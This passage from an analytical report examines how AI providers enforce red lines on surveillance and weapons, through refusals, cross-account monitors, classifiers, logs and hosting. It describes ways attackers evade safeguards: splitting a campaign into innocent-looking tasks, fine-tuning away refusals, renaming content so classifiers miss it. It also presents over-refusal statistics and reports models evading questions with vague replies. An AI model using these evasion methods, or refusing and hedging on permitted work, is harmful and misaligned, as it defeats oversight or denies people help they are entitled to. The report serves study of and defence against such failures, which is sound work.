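This is a serious problem for enforcement through refusals. A customer can fine-tune an open-weight model to remove its refusals, include the project's purpose only in prompts to that model, and use a leading company's model for the difficult pieces. Even if the company has trained its model perfectly, it may not prevent the project.

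Brown and colleagues recount that in 2025 attackers used an outside program to divide an espionage campaign against 30 targets into innocent-looking tasks for Claude, and that Anthropic uncovered the campaign by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. Anthropic also describes a missile development group in Yemen that ran several copies of Claude at once, one to write code, another to do research and a third to review the code. The group split its work so that no single session revealed the full aim. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests.

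Brown and colleagues also built a monitor that looks across accounts. A standard monitor first scores how suspicious each request is. Software then converts the request into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar content, and groups the request with related ones from other users. Once a group contains enough suspicious material, a language model reads the most suspicious requests together and decides whether they belong to one attack. The process noticeably delays only about 1% of requests.

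To test it, they hid the attacks among harmless conversations.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

Looking across accounts helped in both tests and caught attacks earlier. But Brown and colleagues found that the advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows very large, and real services carry far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. At the lowest false-alarm rate in the table, a service with a million harmless conversations a day would wrongly block about 15,000 of them.

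The method would probably do worse against surveillance. It relies on the shared goal making the separate pieces look slightly suspicious, which is plausible when the goal is to break into a computer. The steps in the records example would fall into the same groups as requests from supermarkets and delivery firms, and most would look no more suspicious than those requests.

A provider that supplies the coordinator as well as the sub-agents can do better by training the coordinator to judge the project before dividing it and to pass on the overall purpose with every piece. This gives each sub-agent the facts it would otherwise lack, though it makes the instructions slightly longer. A customer can avoid this safeguard by writing its own coordinator.

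### What a model can do short of refusal

A model that sees a 5% probability that its task serves a forbidden project would usually be wrong to refuse, but careless to continue without comment. The simplest response is to ask what the work is for. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on tests of the model before its release in 2026, says that in cybersecurity tests it tended to raise concerns earlier than the older Claude Sonnet 4.6, for instance by asking what a requested artefact was for before starting on it. Sonnet 4.6 more often helped bit by bit until a clearly harmful step appeared. Anthropic's own experts made this judgement, and they give no figures for how often it happened.

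Asking early matters in the records example, because by step 6 the model has done nearly all the work. The most useful questions are about facts that differ between the two versions and that a programmer would want to know anyway. Examples are how many people the table covers, where the list of names comes from, and what should happen to rows that don't match, all of which an honest analyst can answer in a sentence.

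A dishonest analyst can lie, so the answers are weak evidence. But answering may lead an analyst who was only following instructions to realise what the project is, and a written lie may matter later if an auditor or a court reads the conversation.

The model can also state an assumption and build it into the software. It might write a matching routine that requires a case number, accepts at most 1,000 names and deletes all other rows. The port investigation could run within these limits. The analyst with the population-wide project would have to remove them by hand or ask the model to do it. That request would be much more revealing than any of the original six steps, because someone with 40 suspects has no reason to make it. The removal of the warrant requirement in Mali could have been a similar warning.

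A model could also help with the method but decline to apply it to a whole population. Sonnet 5 did something similar in Anthropic's surveillance tests. It built a system of categories for profiling people, but refused the follow-up request to sort social media posts into them. In the records example, the model could clean the table, match the 40 suspects and write the scoring function, then decline to rank every adult in the country by their visits to demonstrations.

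This approach relies more on scale, which the model can sometimes observe directly, than on a guess about purpose. The detective at the port would be unaffected. But scale alone isn't enough, because banks score millions of customers for fraud, and a model that declined all such work would be wrong very often. The model would have to look for a combination of signs, such as named individuals, sensitive places and no stated reason to examine each person.

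Declining the last step also has little effect if the analyst can run the finished routines without the model, or take Sonnet 5's categories to another model that will apply them. Refusing matters more when the large-scale work itself needs a capable model, for example if the agency wants a written summary of every resident's file. The agency would then have to call the model 260 million times. But each copy of the model would receive only one person's file, and the total would appear only in the program that distributes the files.

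## The cost of false refusals

A model that refused every project that might be mass surveillance would also refuse a detective working on a legitimate case at a port. Most people who ask for help with location data, pathogens or weapons have a permitted reason. If the model refuses, they lose time and may switch to a model with fewer limits. After repeated false refusals, a customer may ask the provider to remove all refusals, including those that enforce a red line.

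### Whose rules define an error

The false refusal rate is the share of permitted requests that a model refuses:

false refusal rate = permitted requests refused / all permitted requests

Suppose an agency sends 1,000 permitted requests and 10 forbidden ones, and the model refuses 30 of the permitted requests and all 10 forbidden ones. The false refusal rate is 3%. The agency may complain about all 40 refusals, but 10 of them were correct.

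Whether a refusal is false depends on which rules are applied, and the provider and the customer may choose different ones. If Claude refuses to rank 260 million residents by their visits to demonstrations, the refusal is correct under Anthropic's usage policy but false under an "any lawful use" clause, unless a law forbids the ranking. A refusal to rank the 40 suspects named in a court order is false under both. Vals AI treated GPT-6 Astra's reluctance to mark targets in drone images as a safeguard, but an army that had bought the model for that job would call it a defect.

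### Two military benchmarks

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the US military's own rules as its standard. Its 519 multiple-choice questions draw on official texts about the law of war, the rules of engagement (which govern when troops may use force) and ethics for defence staff. Claude, GPT and Gemini models wrote the questions from passages in these texts, software removed near-duplicates, and people checked the questions against the sources. One question describes an attack likely to kill 15 civilians and asks what limits apply. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the expected civilian harm isn't excessive compared with the military advantage and the unit takes feasible precautions.

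Johns and colleagues counted every refusal as false because military doctrine provides an answer to every question they asked. Of the 21 models they tested, 15 never refused. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused nine questions (1.7%), DeepSeek R1 seven (1.3%), LLaMA 3 8B and Claude 4.5 Haiku six each (1.1%), Claude 3.5 Haiku three (0.6%) and LLaMA 4 17B two (0.4%). Wrong answers were far more common, and even the best models missed about 5% of the questions. Johns and colleagues call refusal a distinct failure but "not a dominant one".

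Claude 3.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3 8B declined questions about when troops may fire, apparently because of terms like "engage" and "hostile intent". Qwen declined questions about the law of neutrality, perhaps because borders and sovereignty are politically sensitive. These explanations come from reading a few dozen refusals. A stronger test would be to replace "engage" with another word and ask again.

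The refusal rates could be too high or too low. The reviewers screened the questions for violence before the test, which probably removed many that would have caused refusals. But any reply other than A, B or C counted as a refusal, so a model that didn't follow the answer format could look overcautious.

A test with blunter questions gave very different results. For *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026), FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues asked US Army veterans, including one with 20 years in the Special Forces, to write questions that soldiers commonly ask and that a model might treat as unsafe. The researchers then put the 221 questions to 31 general-purpose models. The table compares some of the results with those from ARMOR 2025.

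| Model | Refused in ARMOR 2025 | Refused the veterans' questions | Gave a vague or blank reply | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 94.7% | 1.4% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1.3% | 25.8% | 7.6% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | Not tested | 95.2% | 0.6% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Not tested | 54.6% | 3.0% | 42.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Not tested | 45.1% | 14.9% | 39.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Not tested | 33.5% | 19.3% | 46.6% |

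GPT-5 Mini refused nothing in ARMOR 2025 and almost everything in the veterans' test. This is most likely because ARMOR 2025 has questions about which rule applies, like those in a law exam, while the veterans asked for things that a soldier needs and a terrorist might also want. Neither figure shows how often a soldier would meet a refusal in a normal week, because ARMOR 2025 left out most of the provocative material and the veterans' test consisted entirely of it.

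It's also debatable how many of the refusals in the second test were false. FitzGerald and colleagues consider the questions legitimate because soldiers would ask them. But they used commercial services, where a model has little evidence that the user is a soldier, and a provider may not want it to answer some of these questions for the general public. They also work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models, so they have an interest in showing that ordinary models are unsuitable. Still, these objections can't easily explain the size of the gap.

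Both tests are somewhat out of date because OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced GPT-5.2 and the Claude 4.5 models. Their successors could refuse more or less often. The large differences between models of the same age suggest that refusal rates depend heavily on each provider's choices.

### Refusals at the CDC

The best-known false refusals in government occurred in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused prompts from the CDC. The number and content of those prompts are not public, but a disease agency naturally asks about dangerous germs, and providers train public models to be careful with that subject.

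Anthropic helped make the model usable for the CDC, and during the contract talks it told the Department of Defense by email that the issue was "almost resolved". The Northern District court found no sign that the CDC suspected malice or even negligence, or was unhappy with the solution.

At a hearing in the lawsuit in July, a government lawyer still cited the incident as an example of what the department feared, according to Parloff (2026) in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. Judge Lin objected that the CDC had been using the commercial model. The lawyer replied that a guardrail had still blocked a permitted use, and that the same thing could happen when the safety of troops and civilians was at stake. The appeals court's majority later accepted a related fear, that Anthropic might deliberately design Claude to withhold authorised work, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says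 US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

The lawyer had a point that someone who urgently needs an answer is no better off if the refusal was accidental rather than deliberate. But the incident is weak evidence of sabotage. The CDC could see that Claude was refusing, it reported or otherwise revealed the problem, and Anthropic helped fix it. A saboteur would more likely have the model give subtly wrong answers.

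### A clause asking for "minimal refusal rates"

The department also tried to deal with refusals by contract. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents that The Intercept obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. One was an updated version of OpenAI's 2025 agreement with the department, worth up to $200 million over two years. It called for a special version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". In a separate document dated 6 February 2026, both parties recorded that OpenAI had agreed to an expanded contract with the same version number as the updated agreement, P00003.

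OpenAI and the Pentagon deny that the clause was in the signed contract. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the department proposed it in an earlier draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. However, The Intercept had requested only final contracts, and none of the released documents were labeled as drafts. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the department needed more time to investigate.

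A clerk may have released the wrong file. The matching version number doesn't rule this out, because a draft and a final text can share one. But even by OpenAI's account, the department asked for such a model. By contrast, the government's lawyer said at the July hearing that the government had never asked Anthropic for a special model and only wanted to use the product without outside limits.

A standard of "minimal refusal rates" is flawed because it counts correct refusals as well as false ones, so a model that never refuses anything meets it perfectly. A more careful clause would set a maximum refusal rate for an agreed list of permitted requests and a minimum rate for a list of forbidden ones. The parties would then have to write both lists, which would reopen the argument over what counts as mass surveillance.

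### Why most refusals can be false

Even a low false refusal rate can produce many false refusals when forbidden requests are rare. Suppose a provider screens 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are forbidden. If the screen catches 99% of the forbidden requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the permitted ones, it blocks 99 forbidden requests and 9,999 permitted ones.

| | Forbidden | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
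| Blocked | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
| Let through | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The screen blocks 101 permitted requests for every forbidden one, so 99% of its refusals are false even though its false refusal rate is 1%. The provider may be pleased that only one forbidden request got through, but nearly every user who is refused has done nothing wrong.

Catching more forbidden requests barely changes the share of refusals that are correct, because only one forbidden request is left to catch. To raise that share, the provider has to block fewer permitted requests. For half of the refusals to be correct, the screen could wrongly block only about 100 of the 999,900 permitted requests, or 0.01%. If 10,000 of the million requests were forbidden instead of 100, the original screen would already reach that balance, with 9,900 correct refusals and 9,900 false ones.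 A screen that works tolerably on a forum used by many criminals may therefore be a nuisance in a government office, where forbidden requests are rarer and a larger share of its refusals would be wrong.

The average also doesn't show whose requests are wrongly refused. Questions about payroll or travel rarely trigger a screen. If all 9,999 false refusals fell on the 30,000 requests that concern weapons or disease, the staff who send those requests would have a third of them blocked. Johns and colleagues make a similar point about ARMOR 2025, where the few refusals tended to concern serious matters, such as whom troops may engage or how they must treat detainees.

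Even a low rate of false refusals can often interrupt agents, because their jobs take many steps. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a false block, a permitted job with 100 steps has a 63% chance of at least one interruption (1 − 0.99^100). At 0.1% per step, the chance falls to about 10%. In practice the errors would probably cluster, so some jobs would run smoothly and others would stop repeatedly.

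### When a refusal is worth its cost

A provider can accept many false refusals if the harm it prevents is large enough. Let p be the probability that a request serves a forbidden use. Let C be the cost of a false refusal and H the harm of a wrong acceptance, measured in the same units. If the model refuses, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)C. If it helps, the expected cost is pH. Refusing is the cheaper choice when pH is greater than (1 − p)C, which means when:

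p > C / (C + H)

In the example of the million requests, a blocked request has about a 1% chance of being forbidden. Blocking it makes sense only if accepting a forbidden request does more than 101 times as much harm as refusing an allowed one.

The values below are invented, with C = 1 for an analyst who loses a few minutes.

| Situation | C | H | Refuse if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request, limited harm | 1 | 10 | 9% |
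| Ordinary request, serious harm | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Ordinary request, catastrophe | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |
| Emergency, serious harm | 500 | 1,000 | 33% |

For a rare but catastrophic harm, such as an engineered epidemic, the threshold falls to one in a million. The model should then refuse a biology question that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of helping an attack, even though 99,999 of every 100,000 people who ask it are harmless. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, the model should answer. Nobody can estimate such small probabilities well, and an error of a factor of 100 would reverse the decision. This uncertainty is a reason for providers to ban a few subjects outright, but the bans leave places like the CDC with many of the false refusals.

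An emergency raises the threshold for refusing. If a hospital laboratory needs help at night to work out which patients have a dangerous infection, a refusal could lead to deaths. C is then much larger, and the model should help at probabilities that would normally justify refusing. But people with forbidden aims can claim an emergency as easily as they can cite a court order, so the claim is weak evidence. C is also smaller if a colleague or another program can do the job in time.

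H should include only the harm that a refusal would prevent. In the records example, the probability of a forbidden project was about 5% once the model had seen all the linked steps, as calculated earlier. At that probability, the model should refuse if H is more than 20 times C, and profiling a whole population is surely more than 20 times as bad as delaying one theft investigation. But the analyst already has the software by step 6, so a refusal then would prevent almost nothing and would be hard to justify despite the size of the project. The same refusal at step 3 could be justified, although the evidence is weaker there.

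Even when a red line forbids a use absolutely, the provider has to decide how sure the model must be that a request is for that use before refusing it, and the slightest suspicion can't be enough. If the provider treated H as infinite, the rule would set the threshold at zero, and the model would have to refuse every request that had any chance of contributing to surveillance, including the first step of the port investigation.

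Someone then has to put values on C and H. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this for computer security with five expert ratings: how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how harmful the attack would be, how much skill the task takes, how much the answer would help defenders, and how often legitimate users make such a request. Frequency matters because the benefit adds up over everyone who asks, while a small number of capable attackers do most of the harm.

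Linder and colleagues tell the experts to ignore the user's stated purpose, since a user can easily disguise it. For example, they describe a request to search a company's cloud storage for password files, download them and erase the access logs. Three leading models refused this same task with one introduction and carried it out with another.

The approach seems sensible for that request, because few honest administrators need to erase the logs. It is less useful for surveillance, where the same routine can rank 40 files or 260 million, so it would have to treat the scale and source of the data as part of the content. The ratings are also expert judgements, not measurements, and the provider, the customer and the people under surveillance would probably choose different values for H.

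### Reducing the cost

A provider can reduce the harm from false refusals by giving a customer its own version of the model. This makes sense when the customer's staff are much less likely than the public to misuse answers on a subject and are harmed more by a refusal, as with virology at the CDC. The provider can loosen the restrictions on that subject and keep the others. A disease agency's model could then answer more questions about viruses but still refuse to rank residents by their visits to places of worship, which the agency doesn't need.

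Training a model on the customer's subject may not be enough to prevent false refusals. FitzGerald and colleagues tested a military version of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, and it refused 96.7% of the veterans' questions, compared with 97.0% for the original. The provider has to reduce refusals directly and then test the result. The department and the cloud companies already test every new Claude model on prompts that resemble real work before they approve it, so they could count false refusals at the same time. They would need many prompts to find rare ones. If a refusal occurs once in 1,000 requests, testers need about 3,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

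A tailored model offers less protection against misuse by the customer's own staff. An employee who wants to misuse virology faces fewer obstacles in a version built for virologists, and so does anyone who steals the weights. The provider must also maintain another model and retest it with each release.

When a model is unsure whether a request is harmful, partial help, such as explaining a method without applying it, can be better than either full help or refusal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a false refusal does C = 1 unit of harm and a wrong acceptance does H = 100. If the model can only help or refuse, it should refuse when the probability p that the request is harmful is above about 1%. If a partial answer avoids 80% of the harm of a false refusal and 90% of the harm of a wrong acceptance, it is the best choice for any p between about 0.2% and 7%, and the model should refuse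 outright only above that range.

An honest user still gets less help than the rules allow, and may not notice. In the veterans' test, Claude 4.5 Opus evaded 12.8% of the questions by giving generic replies or changing the subject. A soldier who mistook such a reply for a complete answer could be worse off than one who got a plain refusal and asked someone else. The model should therefore say what it has left out.

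Escalation passes the decision to a person. Johns and colleagues suggest a separate program that checks a model's answers against military rules and sends doubtful cases to a human. A person can look up a court order or phone the detective. But at five minutes each, reviewing all 10,098 blocked requests in the example would take about 840 hours, or 21 weeks for one full-time reviewer. Only 99 of those requests are forbidden, and a reviewer who sees about a hundred harmless cases for each forbidden one might start approving everything.

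The choice of reviewer can be even more contentious. Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, said Anthropic's leaders wanted the department to call the company in real time whenever it needed an exception to a red line, and that this came up at a meeting in December 2025. Anthropic had offered this as a way to relax its own rules. The department saw it as giving a company an "approval role" in military operations, and later cited it as one reason for calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In a fast operation, waiting for a call could do as much harm as a refusal, and the caller might have to reveal secrets. A department lawyer with a security clearance could answer faster, but would apply the department's idea of what is permitted.

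Flagging lets the model finish the work and records the request for later review. An honest user never notices, so C falls to almost nothing and the provider can flag far more requests than it could block. But flagging can't prevent any harm done before the review. A review after one week could still stop most of the harm from a surveillance programme that runs for months, but it would come too late for an air strike. Flagging also needs a reviewer who has the records and a reason to act on them. Anthropic can't see Claude Gov's risk scores, so a flag there can enforce Anthropic's red line only if someone in the government chooses to act on it.

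## What access controls and monitoring can enforce

A provider can act on facts that the model never receives, such as who the customer is, how many requests it sent last month and what its other employees asked for. Whether the provider has these facts depends on where the model runs and what the provider has promised about the customer's data.

### Identity, tiers and hosting

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared 20 ways of monitoring and limiting AI models while they run. A provider usually starts by identifying the user. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all tie requests to an authenticated account, and Anthropic also collects identity documents or biometric data in some cases. A provider can use this information to block people it has banned, link one customer's sessions, and give a disease agency different rules from the public.

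Identity checks work only if each account belongs to one known customer. When an agency gets a model through a contractor, the provider may know only the contractor. Colleagues can also share a login. The same verified analyst could also submit both versions of the records project.

Tiered access means giving customers different models, features or amounts of use. Google, for instance, makes customers agree to extra terms before using certain advanced models. Volume limits are more relevant to mass surveillance. According to Ansari, Anthropic's lowest tier allows 50 requests a minute, and its highest numbered tier allows 4,000, with up to 10 million tokens of input.

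Suppose an agency wants the model to summarize each of 260 million personal files, with one request per file. At 4,000 requests a minute this takes 45 days, and at 50 a minute it takes almost ten years. If each file is about 50,000 tokens long, the input limit allows only 200 requests a minute even in the highest tier, and the job takes two and a half years. The detective with 40 files would never notice the limit. A rate limit is therefore one of the few controls that can separate the two projects without examining the content of the requests. But a large agency will probably negotiate a higher limit, and it doesn't need one if the model only writes the ranking software and the agency runs it elsewhere.

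The provider can also host the model on machines it controls, which keeps the weights out of the customer's hands and lets the provider read, count or cut off all the traffic. Most of the other controls depend on this.

Hosting a model gives the provider less control on a classified network, because the government decides who may enter the network and what may leave it. The provider's filter can be installed there without the provider ever receiving the results. If the customer runs the model on its own sealed machines, the provider loses the control that hosting gave it.

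Encryption only partly limits what a provider can read, because the machine has to decrypt a request before the model can process it. But if only the customer holds the keys to its stored conversations, it can prevent the provider from reading them later. Confidential computing goes further by running the model in a sealed part of the hardware that even the machine's operator can't look into. A classifier would then have to run there too. None of the four companies offered this through their ordinary model services when Ansari checked in May 2026.

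### Classifiers that check every exchange

A classifier can block a forbidden request while the user is still waiting for the answer. The best public evidence comes from Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). The researchers began with written lists of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and forbidden content, such as how to purify restricted chemicals. A model without safety training then wrote requests and answers for each category. The researchers translated and paraphrased these, added known jailbreaks, and trained two classifiers on the resulting data. One checks the request, and the other scores the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

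They invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions on a subject. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. But this version refused far too many harmless requests. A later, more practical version was tested only against automated attacks. It blocked over 95% of them, whereas the unprotected model refused 14%. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

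*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around the older design. Attackers scattered a forbidden question across harmless-looking pieces of software and told the model to reassemble it, or they had the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings" so that the answer looked innocent by itself. The newer classifiers therefore score each answer together with the request. To save money, the latest version first applies a probe, a simple formula that uses numbers the main model has already calculated, and sends only about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier.

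The table counts serious jailbreaks, which got at least half the normal detail on more than five of eight weapons questions.

| Version | Serious jailbreaks found | Attack requests | Real requests blocked | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request and answer scored separately | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Answer scored together with the request | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28 |
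| Two stages, starting with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The evidence that the latest version saves cost is clearer than the evidence that it protects better. If it were no better than the oldest version in the table, attackers would be expected to find about 3.7 serious jailbreaks in 198,000 requests, and there would be about a 12% chance of their finding one or none. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without the probe, though they needed automated tools and considerable effort. Still, a filter that blocks one real request in 2,000 and takes skilled attackers dozens of hours to beat is a strong safeguard by the standards of this field.

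### Why surveillance is harder to classify

All the target questions in the human attack tests concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Instructions for purifying a nerve agent, for example, are dangerous whoever reads them, and few people have a legitimate need for them, so a classifier can often judge a single exchange correctly.

Similar lists for surveillance would be hard to write. Removing duplicate rows from a location table would have to go on the permitted list. Matching phones to named people would belong on both lists, depending on whether a court has named the people as suspects, which the exchange may not show.

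Disguising a request also degrades the results much less here than it does with weapons information. To get weapons information past a classifier, people have to garble their requests, which makes the model worse at the task. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such techniques on Claude Opus 4, and its score on a hard science test fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. If an analyst renames a column from "demonstrations" to "site type 4", the scoring function works just as well.

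ChatGPT answered many of Hussain's openly worded surveillance requests, and a surveillance classifier could still have blocked the worst of them. But the results on weapons don't show how often a classifier would catch neutrally worded requests for data work, or how many supermarkets and delivery firms it would block.

### Logs and Operation Peer Review

Stored logs let a provider look for patterns across many sessions. The provider must keep the conversations, be able to read them, and have people or software review them. Ansari reports that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. If the analyst spreads the six steps of the records project over two months, a 30-day log never contains all of them.

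Some OpenAI customers can get an agreement that OpenAI will keep their content out of these logs or store nothing at all. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but nobody can work out later what the requests achieved together. Companies have good reasons to want such an agreement, such as protecting patient records or trade secrets, and an intelligence agency has even stronger ones.

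Monitoring has uncovered surveillance work, including the protest-monitoring tool that users debugged with ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Operation “Peer Review”* (2025) explains that the company attributed the banned accounts to China partly because their users wrote in Chinese during mainland business hours. The company also concluded from the volume and variety of requests that people were typing them by hand.

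The users had asked ChatGPT to write sales pitches for the tool and to proofread claims that the tool's findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to agents watching protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. One user also asked ChatGPT to work on what looked like an annual performance review, which mentioned phishing emails for clients in China.

OpenAI could read all this, and the users had said plainly what the tool was for. Without the sales pitches, the requests to debug the tool's software might have looked like ordinary programming. OpenAI does not say which clue it noticed first, so the case doesn't show whether monitoring would have found a more careful group.

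The ban probably didn't stop the tool, because its code mostly relied on Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. OpenAI couldn't tell whether or where anyone ran the tool. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) reports that the people behind this and another Chinese operation also used, or tried to use, a second American company's models. By October 2025, OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules, including some that authoritarian governments used to control their populations, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Monitoring therefore catches some misuse, but there is no count of the networks it missed.

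### Suspension

A provider that finds a violation can slow, suspend or end the customer's access. This works as long as the customer still needs something the provider controls, such as an account or a server. Anthropic can't shut down a Claude model already running on the department's systems, and software a model has finished writing keeps working after a ban, as it did in Mali.

Suspending a military customer could also cut off thousands of people doing permitted work, possibly during an operation. The provider would have to expect a severe response, such as the supply-chain designation Anthropic received after a disagreement about terms. A company may therefore be afraid to suspend a military customer even if it is technically able to.

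### Mature tools, powerful customers

Ansari found that 15 of these 20 tools already had a commercial version in use, including account checks, access tiers, rate limits, output filters and suspension. Most of the less mature tools were ways to prove something to an outsider, such as a certificate showing which model produced an answer.

A tool that stops a fraudster may not stop a government, so Ansari also rated each tool against adversaries with different resources. The table shows how many of the 20 tools were adequate against each type of adversary.

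| Adversary's resources | Adversary only sends requests | Adversary runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13 | 9 |
| Medium | 6 | 2 |
| High, such as a state | 3 | 0 |

These numbers are one researcher's judgements, and a second rater checked only a sample of the maturity ratings. But the zero makes sense because filters, logs and account checks depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the machines, and a state that runs its own can switch them off. A provider that insists on hosting the model puts the state in the other column, where at least a few tools work. This is the best argument for OpenAI's arrangement with the Department of Defense.

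### OpenAI's arrangement with the department

OpenAI described the arrangement the day after it signed the deal in February 2026. For the department's classified work, OpenAI's models run only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a computer on board a drone. OpenAI controls the safety stack, including classifiers it runs and updates, and says it won't supply models without safety training. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop". OpenAI claimed that this would let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed".

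OpenAI restated its red lines in July, and they cover its existing work for the Pentagon, according to *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported on 31 August that the Pentagon had since approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work as well. The February description concerns classified systems, so it doesn't show which safeguards protect the newer product.

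On paper, this is much more than Anthropic had, because nobody at Anthropic can read the risk scores that Claude Gov records. But it is hard to "verify" that nobody crosses a red line.

### What OpenAI can and can't verify

OpenAI's classifiers can check the text that passes through its system, including prompts, uploaded files and the model's answers. They have no access to the agency's other databases or to software the analyst has copied elsewhere. If the agency sends millions of personal files through the model, OpenAI could notice from the volume alone. But if the model only writes the ranking routine and the agency runs it every night on its own computers, OpenAI would find at most a few requests for ordinary code.

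To verify that a red line is intact, OpenAI must also be able to trust an absence of alerts. Suppose its classifier misses half of all forbidden surveillance projects and rarely flags a lawful one. A month without alerts then only halves the odds that a forbidden project exists. OpenAI's description of the arrangement does not include a miss rate for its classifiers.

It also doesn't say who receives the alerts. Prompts on a classified network are usually classified, so only cleared staff could read them, and those staff couldn't freely describe them to OpenAI's executives or the public. The government grants clearances, can withdraw them, and can restrict a sensitive programme to a short list of people. OpenAI therefore needs the department's permission to carry out the check, which makes it less independent than it sounds. "In the loop" could mean that researchers read flagged conversations,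 but the only task OpenAI mentions for them is to "help improve systems over time".

Even if an alert reaches the right person, OpenAI may not be free to act on it. According to thezvi, both sides in Anthropic's negotiations cared about the wording because they believed an "all lawful use" clause would make it illegal to build a safety stack that refuses lawful requests. If they were right, a classifier could correctly identify a lawful project that profiles the whole population, and OpenAI would have to let it continue. The March amendment helps by giving OpenAI contract language on which to base a stricter filter. Thezvi reports that OpenAI seems to expect the department to respect its refusals, while others are deeply sceptical.

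It is also unclear how restrictive the models themselves are. Biddle reports that the classified agreement's section on specially adapted models has the same heading as the section of the disputed earlier document that asked for "minimal refusal rates". The government blacked out all the text of the later section. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, said "minimal refusal rates" probably means "little or no safeguards on the model". OpenAI says it rejected that wording. Even if the model were very compliant, a separate classifier could still block requests that the model would accept.

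### Cloud hosting, weapons and surveillance

OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon needs a model on the device, so a cloud-only agreement rules it out. This argument makes some sense for a drone that has to react within a fraction of a second or keep flying when the enemy jams its radio. It is less convincing for a drone with a good connection, or for a system that picks targets hours before the strike. Thezvi reports that Anthropic thought the restriction made no difference because the model would always run in the cloud.

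Surveillance doesn't need an edge device, because the data is already in data centres and a nightly ranking can take hours. Cloud hosting doesn't prevent surveillance, and it supplies the computing power. It helps enforce this red line only because requests pass through a system OpenAI can monitor. In its answers, OpenAI cites cloud-only deployment as a reason its models can't power autonomous weapons, but doesn't mention it when explaining why they can't conduct mass surveillance.

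Dario Amodei made the best-known attack on the arrangement in a memo to Anthropic's staff on 27 February, which leaked to the press. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which cites the published version, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater" and described much of what OpenAI and the department were saying as "just straight up lies about these issues". The Decoder quotes a more measured passage, in which Amodei conceded that such methods "don't have zero efficacy" but judged them "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use.

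Amodei wrote the memo within hours of losing the government's business to a competitor, and its percentages are impressions rather than measurements. People who had sympathised with Anthropic criticised the memo, and Amodei later apologised for it, according to Fortune (2026). But it also made a technical argument, that a model lacks information such as whether a human is involved. The same problem arises with surveillance when a prompt cites a court order.

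OpenAI's arrangement could catch an analyst who states a forbidden purpose, and probably also a programme that sends everybody's files through the model, so calling it "theater" goes too far. But "verify" also overstates what the arrangement can do, because it can't rule out a surveillance system that the model helped to build and that runs elsewhere.

OpenAI could test its monitoring by having cleared staff submit a fake surveillance project on the classified system, without warning the reviewers, and then check whether an alert arrives and whether anyone acts on it. Attestation, in which the hardware certifies what software a machine is running, might help OpenAI confirm that nobody has removed its classifier. Ansari thinks providers could offer attestation for AI models within two or three years.

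### Stacked layers

OpenAI's answer to doubts about any one safeguard is that it has several. Sharma and colleagues compare this approach to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. The arithmetic is impressive if the layers fail independently. Suppose a trained refusal, a classifier and a log review each miss 10% of forbidden projects. The share that gets past all three is:

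0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

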